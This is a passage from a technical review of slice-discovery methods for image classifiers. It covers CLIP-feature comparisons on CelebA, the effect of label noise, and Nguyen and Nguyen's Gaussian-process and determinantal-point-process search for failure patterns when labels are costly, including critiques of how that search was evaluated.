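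| Features | Blond: accuracy on the slice | Blond: compactness | Not blond: accuracy on the slice | Not blond: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |

The accuracies can be compared across the three networks because they don't depend on the graph. All three led to slices with accuracy far below the usual 76.4% for blond people and 98.2% for the others. The slices found with the two alternatives had somewhat lower accuracy than those found with the standard CLIP model.

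The compactness scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the neighbour graph, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether they scored each slice on a graph built from its own features or all three on the same graph. They probably used separate graphs. On a shared ViT-B/32 graph, one would expect the slice that MCSD found by maximising edges in that kind of graph to score highest, but for blond people the CLIP ResNet-50 slice scored higher. If the graphs were separate, the difference between 8.77 and 8.09 may only mean that one network places similar faces closer together, and would not show that the slice makes more sense to a person.

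Yu and colleagues also show five photographs from each of the two new slices of blond people, and find both slices coherent. They don't report how many photographs the three slices share, which would be the most direct measure of how much the result depends on the features. None of the three networks is the hair-colour classifier itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well that classifier's activations would have worked. The best evidence on that question is still the comparison of CLIP features and activations by Eyuboglu and colleagues. Both experiments used methods that look for regions. Connected components may well be more sensitive to the choice of features, because a single edge can merge two of them.

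### Groups of wrong labels

CelebA also shows how wrong labels can produce a slice. Yu and colleagues searched the photographs labelled "not blond" for slices. Samples from Domino's slice showed women with brown or blond hair, as did the photographs with the highest individual losses. Yu and colleagues attribute this to label noise, so the classifier may be correct when it calls one of these women blond.

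A small share of wrong labels can account for a large share of the errors if the classifier is accurate. With 98.2% accuracy on the 16,811 validation photographs labelled "not blond", the classifier makes about 300 errors. If 1% of these labels are wrong, and the classifier recognises the blond hair in those photographs at its usual rate of 76.4%, then about 128 of the 300 errors, or more than 40%, are correct predictions counted as errors.

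Whether false errors form groups depends on how the labels went wrong. Random label mistakes scatter over the graph and have the same effect as a higher error rate. In id_1, flipping 10% of the labels at random would raise the apparent error rate from 9.4% to 17.5%, and more than half of the apparent errors would be false. It would also raise (k − 1)p from 0.56 to 1.05, just past the point where large groups can form by chance.

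Annotators' mistakes, though, usually concentrate on doubtful cases, such as hair between blond and light brown, rather than occurring at random. These photographs probably lie close together in the feature space. The resulting group can pass every test described so far. It is larger than chance groups and stable over a range of k, and its members share a visible trait. Its error rate is just as high on new images because the same annotators labelled those too.

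Such a group is useful to someone who wants to clean the data because it points to a distinction that the annotators drew inconsistently. The same mistakes are probably in the training labels, and the classifier may have learned something wrong from them. MCSD can find such groups, as its results on dcbench's noisy-label slices showed.

A group of wrongly labelled images can be mistaken for a weakness of the classifier. People usually respond to a weakness by collecting more images of that kind or retraining on the ones in the slice, but retraining on wrong labels teaches the classifier to repeat the annotators' mistake. Yu and colleagues ran this risk when they added their slice of women in a vintage style to the training data, because hair colour can be hard to judge in old photographs and they don't mention checking the labels. The improvement on the worst group doesn't rule out the problem,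 since most of it probably came from the blond men they added.

Label noise can also hide failures. If the training and validation labels contain the same mistakes, the classifier may learn them, and its wrong answers will match the wrong labels. These images count as correct and are left out of the error graph, which may break up a real group.

People can check a group by relabelling its members, mixed with some correctly classified neighbours, without seeing the original labels or predictions. For the four patterns in id_1, that means relabelling about 75 photographs plus however many neighbours the user adds. The user should then correct the labels and find the groups again, since a single wrong label can change them. In the nine-image example, a wrong label on d would be enough to join {a, b, c} to {e, f}. Correcting a label can also overturn a confirmed failure pattern, which adding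 a new label cannot do.

### Which remedies have been tested

Using fewer dimensions can reduce feature noise. In the example with two groups, principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, would solve the problem if applied before any rescaling, because the variance is 5 along the gap and 1 elsewhere. If the gap lies along one feature, rescaling gives every direction the same variance, so PCA cannot identify the direction of the gap. PCA also fails when the trait behind the errors causes little variation, as a rare trait often does.

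Reducing the number of dimensions has a limited effect on hubs. Radovanović and colleagues applied PCA and two similar methods to real datasets and found that the skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the features remained. They think the number of features reaches the data's intrinsic dimension at that point, and that reducing it further may discard useful information. Two other methods, which replace the original distances with distances derived from a neighbour graph, generally reduced the skewness but seldom removed it.

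PlaneSpot found many more planted weaknesses with a two-dimensional map than with a sixteen-dimensional one. However, it fits bell-shaped clusters, and nobody has shown that connected components would benefit as much. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest reducing the dimensions for their search algorithm but build their graph from all 512 activations. They compress the features to two dimensions only to plot the groups in four datasets. Their compression method is supervised, meaning it uses labels as well as features, so the gaps between groups may be wider in the plots than in the features themselves.

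*scikit-hubness* (2019) also describes a software package for measuring hubs and correcting them directly, but does not report a test on misclassified images. The proof for density deletion covers only finding clusters in a whole sample.

Resampling is a promising way to detect bridges, although neither Nguyen and Nguyen nor Yu and colleagues report trying it on their groups. The user removes a random 20% of the images, lowers k from 10 to 8 to keep the neighbourhoods about the same size, and finds the groups again. After 100 repetitions, the user counts how often each pair of errors was in the same group when both were present. If only a single image connects two groups, they will separate in the roughly 20 runs where it is missing. If only a chain of three images connects them, at least one of the three will be missing in about 49 runs. Pairs inside a well-connected group should stay together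 almost every time. The user can also crop every photograph slightly and recompute its features to check whether a group survives changes that a person would hardly notice.

Resampling can't reveal a fault that every sample shares. If the features don't encode tilt, the tilted photographs won't form a group in any of the 100 runs, and a wrong label stays wrong in every run. Researchers would need a second set of features to address the first problem and new labels to address the second. Since dcbench supplies both activations and CLIP features, they could build both graphs for the 15 datasets and count how many pairs of errors in each graph share a failure pattern.

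## Finding failure patterns when true labels are costly

Shuffling errors, relabelling groups and resampling images all start with a true label for every image. Nguyen and Nguyen wrote Definition 3.1 for a user who has no true labels yet. Their example is a system that was developed on data from the United States and will soon be used in Canada. If the images are medical scans and a radiologist needs a minute for each, labelling 6,000 takes 100 hours. The aim is to find as many failure patterns as possible while labelling as few images as possible.

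Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues studied this problem before the definition was proposed. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), they search for a fixed classifier's confident mistakes by putting a limited number of questions to an annotator who charges for each answer. One example of such a mistake is a white dog that a classifier calls a cat because every dog in its training photographs was black. Their program groups images with similar features and confidence. It then asks the annotator mostly about images from groups that have yielded mistakes, but keeps trying the others. They warn that no method can beat blind search unless the features distinguish the images on which the classifier fails.

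Nguyen and Nguyen search for connected groups of errors rather than single ones. They assume that predictions cost almost nothing, so the predicted label of every image is known from the start, and that nobody retrains the classifier during the search. The user chooses k and M in advance. Each round then has five steps:

1. Estimate how likely each unlabelled image is to belong to a pattern that the search has not yet confirmed. The researchers call this the image's value of interest.
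2. Choose 25 images that combine high interest with variety.
3. Ask the annotator for their true labels.
4. Look for connected groups of at least M errors among all the images labelled so far. Each new one is a confirmed failure pattern.
5. Update the estimates, and lower them around the confirmed patterns.

### Estimating interest with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few measured values by assuming that similar inputs have similar values. Here the function g gives each image a score that can be any number, and a sigmoid turns the score into an interest between 0 and 1:

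interest = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

A labelled error should have an interest of 1, but that would require an infinite score. The user therefore picks a positive number U to record for errors and a negative number L for correct answers. If the scores average 0 before any labels arrive, the best estimate for an unlabelled image i (the posterior mean) is

mᵢ = kᵢᵀ K⁻¹ g.

The vector g lists the recorded scores, K holds the similarity of every pair of labelled images, and kᵢ holds the similarity of image i to each labelled image.

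Suppose U is 2, L is −2, and the annotator has labelled one image, which the classifier got wrong. An unlabelled image with a similarity of 0.8 to it gets a score of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and an interest of 0.83. If the classifier had been right about the labelled image, the score would be −1.6 and the interest 0.17. An image unlike any labelled image keeps a score of 0 and an interest of 0.5, so images in unexplored regions have higher interest than those near correctly classified images.

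The method also adjusts for uncertainty. If α is the sigmoid of the posterior mean and v is the posterior variance, the interest becomes α + ½v · α(1 − α)(1 − 2α). This correction pulls the estimate towards 0.5 by at most about 0.05, because v is at most 1 with the similarity measure used.

When ten linked errors confirm a pattern, the program changes their recorded scores from U to L, as if the classifier had classified those images correctly. In the example, the neighbour's interest value drops from 0.83 to 0.17, and the search moves elsewhere. The user therefore learns that a pattern exists but may see only a small part of it. A second pattern close to the first also becomes harder to find.

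### Similarity and the bandwidth rule

The similarity of two images is the product of two factors. The first depends on the distance between their features:

exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2h²).

The bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The second factor compares the predicted labels. The program describes each predicted class by the mean and covariance of its images' features, and the factor shrinks as these descriptions diverge, at a rate set by a separate bandwidth. Nguyen and Nguyen reason that an image is more likely to be misclassified if it resembles a known error in both its features and its predicted label.

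Without labels, the user cannot tune the bandwidths by trial and error. If they are too small, each image resembles only itself, K turns into the identity matrix, and a label teaches the program nothing about other images. To prevent this, the researchers set

D_X / h_X² = D_Y / h_Y² = ½ ln((N − 1) / δ²),

where N is the number of images, D_X is the average squared distance between the features of two images, D_Y is the same average for the class descriptions, and δ is √2 × 10⁻⁶.

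With 6,000 images, both ratios equal 17.8. Two images at a typical distance then have a feature similarity of about 0.0001, and similarity reaches 0.5 only at about 28% of that distance. In the earlier example with 512 independent noisy features, no image has a neighbour nearly that close, so the labels would be almost useless to the search. The search depends on real activations having a much lower intrinsic dimension.

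For a classifier with two classes, at most half of all pairs of images have different predictions, and the rule makes the label factor 0.00000002 or less for those pairs. The Gaussian process therefore treats a missed necklace and a falsely detected one as unrelated, however similar the photographs are, but the mutual graph can put both in the same pattern. The researchers allow users to drop the label factor, which removes this mismatch.

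### Why a determinant favours varied batches

The 25 images with the highest interest might be nearly identical, in which case most of their labels would be redundant after the first few. To avoid this, Nguyen and Nguyen use a determinantal point process, a model of random subsets in which similar items seldom appear together. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix formed by the rows and columns for its members.

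For two images with similarity s, that part has ones on its diagonal and s in the other two places, so its determinant is 1 − s², which is close to 1 for unrelated images and 0 for near-duplicates. More generally, if each item has a vector, the determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span, as *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains. Vectors pointing in nearly the same direction span hardly any volume. *Determinantal Point Processes in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Tremblay and colleagues, 2021) compares three points that lie close together, with a determinant of 0.18, to three that are spread out, with a determinant of 0.98. The spread-out set is therefore 5.4 times as likely.

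To balance variety against interest, the search uses the matrix

θ × similarity + (1 − θ) × interest.

The similarity matrix depends only on features, and it gives less weight to images very similar to those labelled in earlier rounds. The interest matrix is a diagonal matrix of the interest values. At θ = 0, which is pure exploitation, the determinant is the product of the interest values, so the search takes the 25 images with the highest values, even if some are duplicates. At θ = 1, which is pure exploration, the search ignores what the annotator has said about errors.

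Suppose the program has to pick two images. Images A and B are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, and each has an interest of 0.8. Image C is unrelated to both and has an interest of 0.5.

| θ | Determinant for A and B | Determinant for A and C | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | A and B |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.53 | A and B |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | A and C |
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.00 | A and C |

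(B and C would do as well as A and C.)

There are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 25 images from 6,000, and finding the best batch is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. The program builds a batch one image at a time, always adding the one that raises the determinant most, and then swaps single images in and out until no swap raises it further. It looks for the highest-scoring batch instead of drawing one at random, so each setting of θ gives the same result on every run.

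Each round takes time proportional to N³ with ordinary matrix inversion, where N is the number of images, or N^2.373 with the fastest method the paper cites. Checking for connected groups adds only time proportional to N. With 6,000 images, the matrices have 36 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, but with a million images they would have a trillion.

### Results on the fifteen datasets

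To test the search, Nguyen and Nguyen hid the labels of their 15 datasets and revealed them batch by batch. They ran the search with five values of θ and compared it with random sampling and two active learning methods, which look for the labels most useful for retraining a classifier. BADGE picks a varied set of images that the classifier is uncertain about, and Coreset picks images that cover the feature space. They skipped the retraining because their classifier stays fixed.

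| Method | Share of images labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found after labelling 10% | Patterns found after labelling 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| θ = 0.25 | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| θ = 0.5 | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| θ = 0.75 | 17% | 14% | 24% |
| θ = 1 | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| Random sampling | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| BADGE | 40% | 0% | 2% |
| Coreset | 44% | 0% | 2% |

(The researchers call the first measure "sensitivity", so a low sensitivity is good.)

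In a dataset of 6,000 images, a search with θ at 0 or 0.25 confirms its first pattern after about 660 labels, compared with about 2,000 for random sampling. The improvement comes from using errors already found, since pure exploration does about as badly as random sampling. BADGE and Coreset do even worse, but they are weak baselines here because they spread their labels widely and so seldom collect the ten linked errors that a pattern requires.

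It is less clear which θ to use. The tie between θ = 0 and θ = 0.25 is due to one dataset, id_1. On the other 14, θ = 0 (pure exploitation) needs 5% of the images on average, and θ = 0.25 needs 10%. After 20% of the labels, the gap between 33% for θ = 0 and 31% for θ = 0.5 is 21 patterns against 17, out of 67. With a single run per dataset, that gap could easily be chance.

Pure exploitation also stalls. In each of the nine datasets with the highest SNR (the ratio of errors inside patterns to errors outside them), it found no more patterns with 20% of the labels than with 10%. These datasets have large patterns, some with hundreds of errors. When the search finds a new error in a distant part of a confirmed pattern, no labelled path connects it to the ten known members at first, so the search may keep rediscovering the same pattern. In id_10, the searches with θ between 0.25 and 0.75 found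 all four patterns after about 100 rounds, or 40% of the images, while pure exploitation found many errors but was slower to find patterns.

### The difficulty of id_1

The five datasets with the lowest SNR are the hardest to search, although the researchers' results tables list them under "Low" noise magnitude.

| Method | id_1 (SNR 0.15) | Five datasets, SNR 0.15–0.47 | Five datasets, SNR 0.69–1.39 | Five datasets, SNR 1.75–3.78 |
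|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 76% | 22% | 4% | 3% |
| θ = 0.25 | 23% | 16% | 9% | 8% |
| θ = 0.5 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Random sampling | 55% | 48% | 29% | 22% |
| Coreset | 76% | 62% | 44% | 27% |

The figures are again the share of images labelled before the first pattern is found, and the second column includes id_1. In id_1, the set of necklace photographs, no method finds any of the four patterns within the first 20% of images labelled, or about 1,200 labels. Pure exploitation takes about 4,600 labels to find its first, far more than random sampling. About 500 of the 572 errors in id_1 belong to no pattern, and Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that a purely exploitative search gets trapped among them. Each such error raises the interest of its neighbours, so the program uses labels on them without linking ten errors. A little variety helps the search leave, but the effect is irregular.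 It finds its first pattern after labelling 23% of the images with θ = 0.25 and 57% with θ = 0.5.

Small patterns are hard to find regardless of noise. A random fifth of the images will contain about four of the roughly 19 members of a pattern in id_1, and the chance that it contains ten or more is about 1 in 600. Finding ten on average requires labelling about half the dataset at random, which fits the observed 55%. The datasets with a high SNR have a larger k and larger patterns, so part of the apparent effect of noise is due to pattern size.

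A user who has labelled 20% of the images and found no failure patterns therefore can't conclude that the classifier has none. The user also doesn't know the SNR in advance, so they can't tell an easy dataset from one like id_1.

### Patterns that the definition itself supplied

Nguyen and Nguyen computed the connected groups from the neighbour graph before hiding the labels, and used these groups as the correct answers in the experiments. A method scores well if it quickly finds failure patterns, as defined in Definition 3.1. The experiments show that the search works, but they can't show that the patterns are meaningful, because the scores could be just as high if the definition grouped errors badly.

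The evaluation is even more circular than that, because the search and the graph both rely on distances between the same activations. The warning by Lakkaraju and colleagues about uninformative features could therefore hardly apply here. It could apply in real use, where the activations may not encode the trait behind a failure.

The search also scores highest on the datasets where large groups could most easily have formed by chance, and finding chance groups quickly has little value. It does worst on id_1, whose patterns are the least likely to be accidental.

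The planted slices in dcbench would have been a better ground truth. Researchers could run the search on activations and count how many labels it needs to find ten errors from the planted slice. They could also build the graph from CLIP features and search with activations, which would show how much of the advantage depends on using the same distances for both steps.

Nguyen and Nguyen also don't compare their search with the simple strategy of asking for the true labels of the predictions in which the classifier has least confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, tested this strategy against an earlier search for confident mistakes, which rewarded finding them all over the feature space. On all four of their datasets, the simple strategy scored higher on the earlier search's own measure and found more mistakes. Nguyen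 and Nguyen's datasets include the classifier's probabilities, but their search uses only the predicted label. Asking about the least confident predictions might not link ten errors quickly, and it would miss confident failures, but it would be easy to try.

### Using labels from elsewhere

The search starts without any labels, although a developer usually has a labelled validation set from before deployment. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) altered Domino to cluster images by CLIP features and predictions, without true labels. They fitted 15 subgroups on validation images and assigned test images to them. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some subgroups and around 90% in most. On skin lesions, one subgroup of 738 images had 5% accuracy.

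These accuracies come from the test labels, but a user who can label only a few images could label a random 30 from each subgroup. That takes 450 labels in total, and 30 per subgroup are usually enough to tell 60% accuracy from 90%. This would find broad regions with a raised error rate using far fewer labels than the search for connected groups needs, but it would miss a pattern of 19 errors scattered through a large subgroup.

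Results from other models can help too. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to find failures of generative models. It can learn which inputs fail together from the scores of earlier models on the same questions, instead of assuming that similar inputs do. It also treats an input as a possible failure if its estimated score plus a multiple of its uncertainty passes a threshold, so uncertainty matters far more than in the small correction that Nguyen and Nguyen apply. A team that has already tested several classifiers on the same images could build its similarity matrix this way. However, ProEval gives no performance estimate when too few comparable models exist, and a new hospital's scans would have no earlier results.

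### Asking about membership instead

The graph and the Gaussian process both group errors by distance, but a person could group them instead. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that retrieves images for a topic, asks the user to mark whether the model handled each one correctly, and then retrieves more images like the failures. The groups stay coherent because the user chooses which topics to pursue.

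Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, ask the annotator directly whether an example belongs to a slice. Every example already has a true label, so the model's errors are known. A few examples are also marked as inside or outside the slice. The program trains a small classifier to predict membership, picks the example whose membership would be most useful to know, gets the annotator's answer and repeats.

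They tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B as features. The slices were human-defined categories, such as comments about women or Christians and comments that readers had reacted to with "disagree". Asking about the examples the membership classifier was least certain about worked better than asking about varied or random ones. On the "disagree" slice, the best set-up reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

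That figure needs caution because Zhang and colleagues report the highest test accuracy that each set-up reached, and a user with no test labels would not know when to stop. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. A simpler membership classifier learned the slices about women and Christians from a few hundred answers, but barely improved on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. The researchers think that shared words make the first two slices easier to learn. They measured only how well the membership classifier recognised a slice, not whether the toxicity classifier did badly on it.

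The method can't replace the search for connected errors, because it assumes that true labels are already available and that somebody noticed the slice before the first question. But membership questions are often cheap to answer because they don't need an expert. For example, almost anyone can say whether a photograph is tilted, while it takes a radiologist to say whether a scan shows a disease.

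The closest evidence for images comes from *FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026). An annotator looks for one class, such as a species of bird, starting with one image that belongs to the class and one that does not. The program retrieves likely candidates by their features and ranks only those, so it can search collections of up to 2.7 million photographs. The Gaussian process cannot search collections that large because its matrices would be too big. When 10% of the annotator's answers were wrong, FunnelAL still beat every competing method on three of five datasets with one set of features and on all five with CLIP features. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test their method with wrong answers. However, annotators may disagree more about which images belong to an error slice, because a description such as "photographed at a tilt" is less precise than a species.

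Rostami and Goodwin also found that exploring from the first rounds slowed discovery on their three smaller datasets. Their program uses only exploitation until its batches contain too few members of the class, then adds exploration. The search for failure patterns could do the same, starting with θ at 0 and raising it once several batches in a row have confirmed no pattern. In id_1, the search might then have moved on from the unlinked errors long before it had labelled three quarters of the images.

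The two kinds of question work best in sequence. Once the search has linked ten errors and someone has proposed a trait, such as tilt, membership questions can gather the photographs needed to check for the completeness problem. The annotator must then give true labels for a fresh random sample of these photographs. Labels from the search can't be used for this check because the program selected those images as likely errors.
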